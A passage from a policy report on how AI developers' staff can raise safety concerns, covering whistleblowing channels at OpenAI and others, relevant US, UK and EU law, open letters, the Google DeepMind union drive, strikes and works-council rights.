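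An employer can reduce the conflict with a fixed rule that any report about an executive, or about a decision an executive approved, goes directly to a board committee. OpenAI leaves this to judgement. Under its policy, Compliance "may" escalate a safety concern, and OpenAI (2026) likewise says in its summary of the policy that certain issues may go to the board's Audit Committee. Directors who see only the reports Compliance selects cannot tell whether it selects well. A quarterly list of all reports, with names removed, would let them check.

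### Anonymity

Asking for a name deters frightened staff, but an ordinary anonymous form leaves investigators unable to ask follow-up questions. A two-way system solves much of this problem by giving reporters a code they can use to return and answer questions. OpenAI's Integrity Line is two-way, and OpenAI says it cannot use the system's metadata to identify reporters. When xAI answered the 2025 survey, it allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the sender.

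Software cannot hide a reporter's identity if the report contains something only a few people knew. Investigators can help by interviewing more people than necessary, so that their questions do not point to one source. Debevoise advises investigators who know a reporter's name not to share it, to prevent retaliation and avoid influencing witnesses. OpenAI promises only in the EU appendix of its policy to ask for a reporter's explicit consent before revealing their identity beyond authorised staff, except where the law requires disclosure.

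### Deadlines and appeals

OpenAI aims to confirm receipt of misconduct reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days. The institute gave OpenAI full marks for these deadlines, but OpenAI's procedure for AI safety concerns does not include them. In that procedure, the company says only that Compliance will tell an anonymous reporter when the review is over.

In the 2025 survey, Google DeepMind claimed the strictest deadlines for handling reports: confirmation within seven days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90. It said staff could go to regulators if it missed them. In 2026 it reported no changes, but the institute gave it 0 for confirming receipt within seven days. Google's internal policy is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the company's claim or the institute's score is correct.

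A 30-day deadline for answering a concern can be longer than the decision takes. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, so a concern about restarting training would have needed an answer within a week. Short deadlines are hard to meet when a concern is technical, though, and a hurried answer may be wrong. A company could ask each person who reports a concern whether a decision is pending and, if so, require a reply before the decision is made.

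Delay also frustrates staff, and Debevoise warns employers that frustrated whistleblowers take their complaints outside the company. It also describes a US Justice Department programme, begun in 2024, that pays eligible informants a share of forfeited money for information about crimes the government did not already know about. This gives employees with such information a reason not to wait for the company's answer.

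An appeal gives a staff member's report a second review, ideally by someone who had no part in the first. Google DeepMind scored 5 out of 10 for its appeal process, and every other company scored 0. If the channel accepts reports of any credible risk, companies may reasonably worry that staff would appeal every decision they disagree with. They could limit appeals to cases where the reviewers missed evidence, had a conflict of interest or never addressed the main point.

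### Publishing the policy and the results

AIWI distinguishes levels of openness. At the lowest, a company states only that it has a policy. At the next, it publishes the full policy, including who investigates, how long they have and how to appeal. At the highest, it also regularly publishes figures on how staff use the channel and what happens to their reports.

None of the nine developers had reached the highest level by June 2026, and the Future of Life Institute gave all of them 0 for measuring whether their channels work. Anthropic, which came closest, has committed to monitoring compliance with its policy and once disclosed some usage information in a review with METR. Large companies in other industries go further, and the institute lists Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among those that publish annual whistleblowing statistics.

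Publishing the policy invites criticism that the company can use. AIWI sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on its first policy and judged that the second addressed eight of them at least in part. OpenAI had already begun the revision, so the changes can't all be credited to AIWI. Publishing results is riskier, because in a small company even a count of reports by topic may reveal who complained. Managers may also discourage reports if they think a high number looks bad. Since a low count may reflect fear, the company should also publish a second figure. The institute suggests an anonymous survey, with a target of at least 70% of staff agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

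Even a complete policy is weak evidence of how a company treats the people who use it. Meta scored 4.7 for its policy while it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director. OpenAI dismissed an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January 2026 after she opposed an erotica feature for ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination. The institute finished collecting evidence before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

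### How many reports get through

Suppose that 200 employees have each seen a different serious problem. In this invented example, 60% of them know about the channel, half of those trust it, and 70% of those who trust it expect a report to have some effect. The number who report is

200 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 42

The company could use posters and training to raise awareness to 90%, or it could reply to every report and tell all staff what it changed. The table is based on the assumption that, under the second option, the share who expect an effect would rise to 90%, and the share who trust the channel would rise to 60% because people could see that reporters came to no harm.

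| What the company does | Know | Trust | Expect an effect | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 50% | 70% | 42 |
| Publicity | 90% | 50% | 70% | 63 |
| Visible replies | 60% | 60% | 90% | 65 |
| Both | 90% | 60% | 90% | 97 |
| Publicity, then staff hear that a report vanished | 90% | 30% | 70% | 38 |

Visible replies do as well as publicity in this example only because they also raise trust. If they convinced everyone that reports have an effect but left trust at 50%, the company would receive 60 reports. The last row shows that advertising a channel that does not work can leave fewer people using it than at the start, even though more know about it.

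Employees who learn about the channel from a poster may trust it less than those who already knew about it, which would make publicity less effective than calculated. A company can estimate all three shares with an anonymous survey and then try to raise the lowest.

Ignoring a report can also cause harm outside the reporting channel. According to the Future of Life Institute, an Alibaba employee went public in 2021 with an accusation of sexual assault after the company had ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba fired the manager she accused, and later fired her for "spreading false information". It also fired ten colleagues who had publicised the case internally. An executive who resigned over the scandal denied having ignored her complaint. The case did not involve AI safety, but colleagues who saw what happened might become less willing to report any kind of concern.

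### What pilots and hospitals can teach

NASA has run the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator since 1976 and has received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. NASA cannot fine or dismiss any of them. Its staff remove names before adding a report to the public database, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach if the person reports it within ten days. A monthly newsletter shares what NASA has learned from reports, which gives the people who report a visible reply.

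The total of two million reports does not show what share of problems people report. The waiver gives pilots a selfish reason to report their own mistakes, but it would not motivate a researcher who objects to an executive's decision, because she has no penalty to escape. AI developers could therefore copy the outside recipient and the newsletter more easily than the waiver. A waiver would still suit an engineer who had accidentally switched off a safeguard and was tempted to say nothing.

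Reporting channels can miss most incidents. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department reported that hospitals' incident systems had captured only about 14% of the cases in which care had harmed patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Staff often did not think they had to report the harm. The 21% reporting rate in the invented example (42 reports out of 200) looks somewhat optimistic by comparison. The hospital figure also suggests that staff need to know what to report as well as where to report it, so a list of examples such as OpenAI's is useful.

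### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most specific law. It protects staff who report that a developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, even if those activities are legal. The protection covers reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company. The act also requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so breaching a framework breaks the law.

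The act's protections have large gaps. "Catastrophic" means roughly that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a chatbot that harms users one at a time would not normally qualify. The act covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, which may exclude an engineer on another team who notices a problem. It does not cover disclosures to journalists. Illinois's SB 315 contains the same two protections.

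SB 53 also requires large developers to run a channel that accepts anonymous reports and gives the reporter monthly updates. According to AIWI, developers must also report to officers and directors every quarter and remind staff of their rights every year. AIWI found no commitment to the monthly updates, quarterly reports or yearly reminders in OpenAI's policy, though OpenAI may provide them in practice. But OpenAI opens its anonymous line to all staff, which seems to go further than the act requires.

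Older state laws fill some of the gaps. Debevoise names section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code and section 740 of New York's Labor Law as laws under which a dismissed employee could sue. California's protects employees who report law-breaking. New York's also protects those who report a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the practice is legal.

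The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, including, since 2 August 2026, the AI Act. A company must normally confirm receipt of a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Staff may report to an authority without telling the company first. The directive protects them for going public only in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger or an earlier report led to no appropriate action.

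The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a report that a company skipped an assessment would probably qualify for protection. A researcher who thinks the company assessed the risks properly but accepted too much risk might have no breach to report. OpenAI's EU appendix helps a little because it also protects good-faith reports when it is unclear how the law applies.

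As of January 2026, when AIWI wrote about the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, Congress had not passed it, and the United States had no equivalent federal statute for AI. As introduced in 2025, the bill would protect reports of security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. This would include some dangers that break no law.

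Staff who report a concern only through the company's channel can be left without federal protection against retaliation. The Supreme Court has ruled that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, do not protect someone who reports internally but not to the SEC. AIWI therefore advises staff to see an independent lawyer before raising anything serious. An employer that wants staff to come to it first could pay for that advice and promise in the employment contract not to retaliate, so that protection does not depend on which law applies.

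### False reports and leaked secrets

Employers have good reasons to worry about some disclosures. A report might name an innocent colleague or describe an unfixed security flaw. OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it forbids except where the disclosure is legally protected. It cites the importance of its technology for national security.

A company can punish deliberately false reports and still protect honest mistakes, provided it does not treat every claim it fails to confirm as a lie. Debevoise advises employers to take even vague or inflammatory complaints seriously, because they may include one valid concern among several baseless ones. It also notes that the SEC's 2025 report to Congress highlighted frivolous claims for rewards, but people who use an internal channel have no reward to seek.

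Safety concerns are harder to report when the evidence is confidential, as it often is. OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure to outsiders, including leaks to the media, as misconduct, and Compliance and Security are among the teams that investigate misconduct. An employee who asks Compliance whether she may show a test result to an outside evaluator is therefore asking a team that might later investigate her for doing so. Staff could more safely put such questions to a separate adviser who takes no part in leak investigations.

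The company can also name outsiders who may receive confidential evidence, such as a regulator or an evaluator under contract, and give staff a secure way to send it. An employee could then support her concern with evidence without copying files to a personal device, and the company would know the material had gone only to people it had approved. She would also need to be allowed to contact them without asking her manager first.

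## Organising staff to act together

Managers may ignore a concern that one person raises through a reporting channel, but a group is harder to ignore and punish. Staff can write an open letter, form a standing group, win recognition for a union or stop work. The table lists these actions from mildest to strongest.

| Form | Steps | Legal protection | Cost to a participant | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
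| Open letter | Agree on one request, collect the first names in private, publish | US: covers joint action over working conditions. UK: little, outside union activity and whistleblowing | An evening, and a name on record | Embarrassment |
| Standing group | Choose organisers, talk outside company systems, agree on demands and on who speaks | As for a letter | Months of work, visible to managers | Can check whether the company keeps its promises |
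| Recognised union | Recruit members, ask the employer, apply to a public body, usually win a ballot | Strong, with a duty on the employer to bargain | Dues and a long campaign | Compulsory talks on a limited list of subjects |
| Strike | Agree on a demand, hold a ballot where the law requires one, stop work | Depends on the demand and the procedure | Lost pay, perhaps the job | Halts research or maintenance |

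### Open letters

Google staff won the best-known victory in 2018. Thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a programme under which Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. But Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports that Google quietly removed the promise from its website in February 2025. Maven continued without Google, and the US military has reportedly used it for targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

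Similar letters achieved less in 2026. Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed one against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons in March, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. More than 600 Google employees then opposed a deal that lets the Pentagon use the company's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", but Google made the deal anyway. Fewer people had signed than in 2018, but refusing had also become riskier for the company. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted comparable contracts. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon told defence contractors to stop using its products.

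*Pacing the Frontier*, the large staff letter of July 2026, asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*. The signatories were therefore asking for the means to slow down, and could disagree about when to use them.

Early reports put the number of signatures at just over 1,100, and the total later passed 1,300. They came from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines. The totals don't show what share of each company signed, which matters because 300 names would be a far larger share of the staff at Anthropic than at Google. Senior signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Boris Cherny, who heads its Claude Code product; the OpenAI co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba;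 and Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta.

Anthropic researchers risked little by signing a letter that their chief executive had signed, but the letter put little pressure on management, which supported it. In September, Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, supported him. His call came after the letter, but also after the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

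### Standing groups

By September some AI researchers were joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, an attempt to provide the follow-up that open letters lack. It aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", and Mishkin urged those who remained in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage.

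Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported in November that the coalition was supporting interested employees and looking into other ways to organise. Neither he nor The Irish Times gives a membership figure or describes a concession the group has won, so its influence is unknown.

Alexander's essay makes the fullest case for organising AI staff. He thinks they can skip slow union recognition, because a dozen top researchers who threaten to leave will get a meeting even if the law doesn't require one. A group could demand that a company hire outside evaluators by a fixed date, or that it disclose how much computing power goes to safety research. He adds that staff who trust their executives should organise too, because a company's promises are more believable if its employees have said they will protest when it breaks one.

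### What American law protects

Alexander relies on a part of US labour law that does not require a union. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects "concerted activity", in which two or more employees act together over their working conditions. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that a company had broken the law by firing seven non-union machinists who walked out of a freezing workshop.

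The act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, dismiss, promote, discipline, assign or direct others, or whose recommendations on such matters carry weight. Courts also exclude managers who make company policy. Coverage depends on duties rather than job title, so a senior researcher who only advises colleagues may well be covered, but a research lead who assigns work and decides on promotions probably is not. Alexander's essay does not mention these exclusions, which often apply to the people a developer would find hardest to replace. The developer may lawfully dismiss excluded staff for joining collective action.

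The demand also has to concern the employees' own interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this can include appeals to legislators, but that some causes are too remote from the job. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, applied the test narrowly in a 2004 case about a nursing home called Waters of Orchard Park. Staff had phoned a state hotline about excessive heat. The board refused them protection because they had acted out of concern for the residents, although they were working in the same heat.

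Most AI safety demands are also made on behalf of other people. Alexander accepts that "AI might destroy the world" would probably not count as a complaint about working conditions, since it would harm everyone else just as much. He suggests choosing demands about issues that also affect staff as employees, such as automated AI research, which threatens researchers' jobs. This approach is sound but limited, and organisers should state in writing from the start how each demand relates to the job.

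Protection against dismissal is also broader than the duty to bargain, which applies only once a majority union exists. The Supreme Court has allowed employers to decide the basic direction of the business without bargaining, though they must still bargain over the effects on staff. The table applies these rules to typical demands, but only as a rough guide, because labour boards and courts have hardly dealt with AI safety and the board's approach shifts with its membership. The last column covers British bargaining under compulsory recognition.

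| Demand | US: protected if staff act together? | US: must the employer bargain? | UK: must the employer bargain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severance pay for researchers replaced by AI | Yes | Yes | Probably, as pay |
| No punishment for raising concerns | Yes | Yes | Only if it agrees to |
| More staff for an overworked safety team | Probably | Arguable | Only if it agrees to |
| A personal right to refuse military projects | Probably | Arguable | Only if it agrees to |
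| Outside audits of models | Doubtful without a link to the job | Probably not | Only if it agrees to |
| A delayed launch or a cancelled contract | Doubtful without a link to the job | Probably not | Only if it agrees to |

Legal protection is also slow. The board can order a company to reinstate a fired worker with back pay, but a contested case can last for years. The act also doesn't give staff a general right to publish trade secrets, so a group that wants to release test results needs legal advice first.

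### The union drive at Google DeepMind

In London, Google DeepMind staff are trying to win recognition for a union. Their campaign began in February 2025, when Google dropped its promise on weapons and surveillance. They want Google to restore the promise, end the use of its AI by the US and Israeli militaries, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. They say little about AI escaping human control. Sofia Liguori helped organise the campaign before she resigned in October 2026. According to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, she said the danger lay in "a specific human choice" and thought that attention to "rogue" models let executives avoid responsibility.

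In May 2026 the unions Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU) asked Google to recognise them. CWU members at DeepMind had voted 98% in favour. This figure is weak evidence of their colleagues' views, since people who have already joined a union are likely to want one. The company told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise. Google declined the request but offered talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that this opened a 20-working-day window, which the two sides could extend.

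The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the tribunal that can force an employer to recognise a union. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Tom Hewett, a DeepMind spokesperson, replied that the company had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and "acted in good faith from the outset". Both statements come from a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026).

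Staff had not voted as of 1 December. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) expected a vote soon, but no report shows that the committee has ordered one.

Reports also differ on the size of the proposed bargaining unit, the group of workers for whom the unions would negotiate. WIRED, which saw the application, puts it at roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles. Steinhorn gives 1,200, but she uses the same number for the whole London office, so WIRED's figure is the better one. The committee will get an exact number because Google has to give it a list of everyone in the unit.

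### How recognition works in Britain

An employer can recognise a union voluntarily. If it refuses, the union can apply for compulsory recognition under rules that Parliament recently made easier to meet. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Statutory Recognition* guidance, which covers applications received from 30 October 2026, requires at least 10% of the bargaining unit to be union members. At DeepMind that means about 100 people. If more than half are members, the committee can normally recognise the union without a ballot. Otherwise it holds a secret ballot, and the union needs a majority of the votes cast.

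Before 6 April 2026, the union also had to show that most of the unit was likely to support it, and then win the votes of at least 40% of the unit (Central Arbitration Committee, *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*, 2026). If half of a unit of 1,000 DeepMind staff voted and 60% of them said yes, the union would get 300 votes, which is enough now but would have been 100 too few under the old rules.

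Once the committee accepts an application, neither side may threaten, bribe or punish workers to influence the result. If the employer ignores an order to put right a breach, the committee can recognise the union without waiting for a vote. The union can also ask for access to the workers.

The procedure is slow, however. The committee has 10 working days to accept an application. The parties then have 20 to agree on the bargaining unit, and if they can't, the committee has 10 to decide it. If the committee calls a ballot, the union has another 10 to withdraw, and the vote takes place within 20 working days of someone being appointed to run it. If every step takes the full time allowed, DeepMind staff would vote around late February 2027, and the committee can extend most of the deadlines. A recent case at an Apple shop in Cambridge took more than a year. The CWU applied in May 2025, and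 the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) declared in June 2026 that the union was not entitled to recognition.

A union that applies for recognition too early and loses the ballot can't apply again for substantially the same group for three years. The committee must also reject an application if another independent union already has an agreement covering even one worker in the unit. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google has just agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices under a new right of access. Access is not recognition, so it does not block the CWU and Unite, but separate unions recruiting in one building would be wise to coordinate.

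Majority support is also uncertain, because well-paid technical staff can reject a union when all of them are asked. Rockstar, which makes the Grand Theft Auto games, balloted more than 1,500 British staff on union recognition, starting on the day of the DeepMind application. Turnout was 93.2%, and 75.3% of voters said no, according to LBC's *GTA developer Rockstar’s UK staff vote against union recognition deal*. The timing may have favoured management, since Rockstar was launching one of the most successful games in history that month.

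### Whether bargaining can reach the choice of projects

Winning the ballot would not give DeepMind staff a say over military contracts. Compulsory recognition covers pay, hours and holidays, and anything else only if both sides agree to include it. Management reportedly takes the same view and is largely right about the law. The unions themselves formally requested bargaining on pay, hours and holidays, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*.

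Some of the four demands are more achievable than others. The British statute that defines collective bargaining lists terms of employment, discipline and the allocation of work among the subjects it covers. A personal right to refuse certain projects fits that list, so Google could sign an agreement on it without giving up control of its contracts. Ending a contract with an army does not fit, and whether an ethics body fits would depend on what powers Google gave it.

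Recognition could still affect the other demands indirectly. Google would have to meet regularly with elected representatives, who could raise military work even if it was not on the agenda. It might also make a concession on ethics to avoid a dispute over pay. But staff who vote yes because they expect to cancel the Pentagon deal may be disappointed.

### Strikes and refusals to work

A strike puts the most pressure on an employer and carries the most legal risk. In the United States, an employer may not dismiss staff for striking over working conditions, but it may hire permanent replacements. Alexander describes this as a way for the company to fire strikers afterwards. This slightly overstates the risk, because replaced strikers generally keep a right to return when suitable jobs open up. Strikes over other safety issues carry no protection against dismissal, but Alexander worries less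 about them because he thinks developers would not dare dismiss dozens of researchers worth tens of millions of dollars each. This may be true of famous researchers, but less so of the junior engineers who would have to join them.

Before calling a strike in Britain, a union must ballot its members and give the employer notice. The dispute must also mainly concern matters such as terms of employment, discipline or the allocation of work. A strike for a right to refuse military projects could probably meet that test, but a strike to make Google leave Israel probably could not, and Google could go to court to stop it. British law also bars unions from calling strikes in support of workers at another company.

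DeepMind staff have considered a milder "research strike", in which they would keep working but avoid anything likely to significantly improve core products such as the Gemini assistant. Managers might take weeks to notice, which is safer for participants but reduces the pressure. A research strike is legally riskier than it looks, because American law generally does not protect employees who refuse part of their work while on full pay, and British law treats such refusals as industrial action that needs a ballot.

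Google has punished disruptive protest before, dismissing American employees after sit-ins in 2024 over Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. When Google announced the Pentagon deal, Liguori protested more quietly by using sick leave and holiday to stop working. She later said that staff "should have gone on strike this year".

A strike over safety can also make systems less safe if the strikers are the people who watch for break-ins or test models before release. Hospital unions usually keep emergency wards staffed during a strike. AI staff could similarly continue monitoring and incident response, and stop only the work that makes models more capable. A partial strike needs careful legal planning, for the reasons above.

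### Agreements between staff at rival companies

A developer that slows down alone may fall behind. Executives could agree to slow down together, but according to The Irish Times they fear antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a professional body's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous cut-price engineering.

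Alexander proposes that workers make the agreement instead. Suppose OpenAI wants to build a model whose new design makes its reasoning harder to monitor, and says that Anthropic will build one if OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI's staff group could ring its counterpart at Anthropic. If both groups promised to refuse the work, neither company would need to fear the other overtaking it. He admits that Meta or DeepSeek could still go ahead, but governments might later adopt the agreement as a standard.

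Alexander is right that workers have more freedom here than companies do. The Clayton Act of 1914 states that human labour is not an article of commerce. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court exempted unions from antitrust law as long as they act in their own interest and do not combine with non-labour groups. Both conditions are problems for Alexander's plan. The court meant workers' interest in their jobs and conditions, and refusing a model design for the sake of humanity does not obviously serve that interest.

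The second condition, that no businesses join the scheme, is harder still to meet. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), New York electricians had agreed with local manufacturers and contractors to keep out equipment made elsewhere. The workers gained jobs and better pay, but they lost the exemption because businesses had taken part. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court added that a union may not agree with one group of employers to impose terms on their competitors. So if Altman hinted that his staff should call Anthropic, and the two companies then held back, a court could treat the arrangement as a deal between companies.

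Alexander concedes that his example may be borderline legal, depending on whether it looked like a tacit agreement between the two chief executives. He welcomes such cases because they would bring publicity and, he expects, only weak penalties. Participants should be more cautious, since a successful private antitrust suit in the United States brings triple damages. Formal unions at both companies could bargain jointly and would have a stronger antitrust exemption, but it would mainly cover subjects on which employers must bargain, and model design is probably not one of them.

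Two kinds of coordination are much safer. Staff at rival companies can make the same demand about their own jobs, such as a minimum number of people to monitor each training run. They can also lobby the government together, which antitrust law generally allows even competing companies to do. *Pacing the Frontier* did the latter, and this legal latitude is one practical advantage of asking Washington for a slowdown instead of the developers.

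### When OpenAI's staff overruled the board

The largest display of staff power at an AI developer gives reason to doubt Alexander's assumption that more power for staff means more safety. On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI removed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three days later, employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed. Altman was back within five days of his removal, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left the board.

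The signatories stood to lose a great deal of money if the company collapsed. OpenAI had been arranging for investors to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. Threatening to leave also carried little risk, because Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone who left.

On one reading, staff protected their wealth against a board whose legal duty was to the non-profit's mission. On another, they acted reasonably given what they knew. The board had given them no evidence, and the likely alternative was that the whole company would move to Microsoft, where the non-profit would have had no power over it. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on the control of future AI systems, called for the board to resign. He almost certainly cared about safety, and he left six months later complaining that it had "taken a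 backseat to shiny products".

Some people may also have signed out of fear. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She was a party to the dispute, but the number of signatures is consistent with her account. Once several hundred employees had signed, the people who hadn't signed stood out. This is the threshold model in reverse, because not signing becomes riskier as the list grows.

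Whether safety was at issue is also disputed. WilmerHale, the law firm that OpenAI's new board accepted as its investigator, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. If so, the staff who signed the letter were not opposing caution. But the letter showed later boards what could happen if they dismissed a popular chief executive, whatever the reason.

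Almost everyone signed, so the signatures don't show which of these motives staff had. They do show that staff power serves whatever most of the staff want at the time. This affects which form of organisation suits safety. A recognised union has to represent everyone in its unit, including people who want to launch sooner because they own shares. A voluntary group can limit its membership to people who support a written list of safety demands, though it will speak for fewer staff.

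### How long the leverage will last

Few people in the industry have experience of organising. According to figures quoted by Steinhorn, 3.7% of American workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10% of workers elsewhere. High pay and share options help explain why. Low membership leaves new groups without trained representatives or a strike fund, so they depend on outside unions or on volunteers with demanding jobs.

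AI researchers make up for this by being hard to replace. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that the company worries so much about losing people that it has had no layoffs in years. But the same researchers are building systems meant to do research. Alexander thinks AI could start to make them obsolete as soon as 2027, and DeepMind's organisers give the same reason for acting now. The date is a guess, but researchers could lose leverage before their work is fully automated. If AI agents could keep most experiments running for a month, a month-long strike would do the company little harm.

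Staff who expect their leverage to shrink should use it now to obtain commitments that will still be binding later. Google could delete its 2018 promise because it was only a statement on a website. A contractual right to refuse projects would be harder to withdraw, though it would protect only people who still had a job.

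## Giving workers formal rights in the decision

Workers have a formal right in a decision when a law or contract requires the employer to inform, consult or persuade their elected representatives before it acts. If the employer skips a step, the representatives can go to an arbitrator or a court. Unlike a letter or a strike, a formal right doesn't depend on staff who are willing to take a risk, so it also benefits those who would never sign a letter.

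### From notice to a seat on the board

The table lists the main rights from weakest to strongest.

| Right | What triggers it | What workers learn | Can they stop the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The employer is about to use a type of system named in a law or contract | That the system will affect them | No |
| Consultation | The employer is planning a change | The plan and its likely effects, in time to reply | No, but the employer has to hear them first |
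| Bargaining under a contract clause | The employer proposes something the clause describes | Whatever the clause specifies | Usually not once the employer has bargained in good faith, unless the clause says more |
| Works council consent | The plan is on a list of subjects in the law | The plan, the documents behind it and often an expert's advice | Yes, until both sides agree or a neutral body decides |
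| Board seats | The matter reaches the board | The same papers as other directors | Only with enough votes or a veto |

"Consultation" can mean very different arrangements. Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which appears to be a draft from its contract talks with a union, lets the university use AI "in its sole discretion". The union may raise concerns in a joint committee, but the committee cannot restrict the university's use of AI. *Technology, Artificial Intelligence, and Automation* (2025), a proposal from the health workers' union 1199SEIU to the hospital group Kaleida Health, would also leave the final decision to the employer. But it would give the union notice of major new technology and access to the employer's experts, so nurses could ask how often a tool makes mistakes.

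The timing of consultation can matter as much as the strength of workers' formal rights. A hospital that consults nurses before it chooses a supplier can still ask for a different product. Once it has signed a five-year licence, it has a strong reason to defend its choice.

### What European law requires when an employer installs AI

The EU's AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before subjecting those workers to a high-risk AI system. High-risk systems include those that select job applicants, influence promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, or monitor performance. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators have postponed it to 2 December 2027 for these systems.

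The employer does not have to show staff any test results or wait for their agreement. Workers will also be able to ask for an explanation when such a system has contributed to a decision that seriously affects them, but by then the employer is already using it. A coding assistant that introduces security flaws would not normally trigger the notice duty, because the act does not class it as high-risk.

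An EU directive from 2002 adds a right for workers to be consulted about decisions likely to substantially change their work. Depending on the country, it covers companies with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20. The AI Act also lets member states give workers stronger rights, and Germany already does.

Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, staff can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five regular employees. The employer must tell the council in good time about plans to use AI in work procedures and discuss the effects on staff. Since 2021, the law has also presumed that a council needs an outside expert when it has to assess AI, so the council no longer has to prove the need. The employer pays for the expert.

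The council's strongest power applies to technology that monitors staff. The employer needs the council's consent to introduce it, and the courts have extended this to any technology capable of monitoring behaviour or performance, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. If a warehouse company wanted software that assigns tasks and records how fast each person works, the council could refuse consent until the company agreed not to dismiss anyone based on those records. If talks failed, either side could seek a binding decision from a conciliation board, which has a neutral chair and equal numbers of members from each side. If the company started using the software without waiting for consent or a board decision, the council could ask a labour court to stop it.

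This power can be narrow. In January 2024 a works council asked the Hamburg labour court to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts. The court refused because the company could not see what staff typed and so could not use the chatbot to monitor them. A German council may therefore be able to block a harmless time-tracking tool but not a chatbot that gives customers dangerous advice. Councils also share decisions on preventing accidents and protecting health at work, but those rules protect staff, not the public.

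Many German workers have no council to use these rights. Staff have to organise an election to create one, and only around two-fifths of private-sector employees work somewhere with a council.

### What unions have negotiated in America

US law does not provide for works councils, so American workers mostly depend on union contracts. *Worker Power and Voice in the AI Response* (2024), from the Center for Labor and a Just Economy at Harvard Law School, puts union membership in the US private sector at about 6%.

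The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won its first AI terms after a strike of about five months in 2023. Under these terms, as described in WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a studio may not require a writer to use AI, and a writer who wants to use it needs the studio's consent. The studio must tell writers if material it gives them came from AI. It also can't pay a writer only the lower rewrite fee for working from an AI-generated screenplay, because the contract treats the writer as the first author. The studios also agreed to meet with the union to discuss their current and planned uses of AI.

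The union has used its right to meet with studios. Its magazine, Written By, reports that the union met every major studio individually and saw no evidence that they were using AI to generate written material. This is some evidence that the terms work, but the union depends on what studios disclose and what writers notice, so it could miss some uses.

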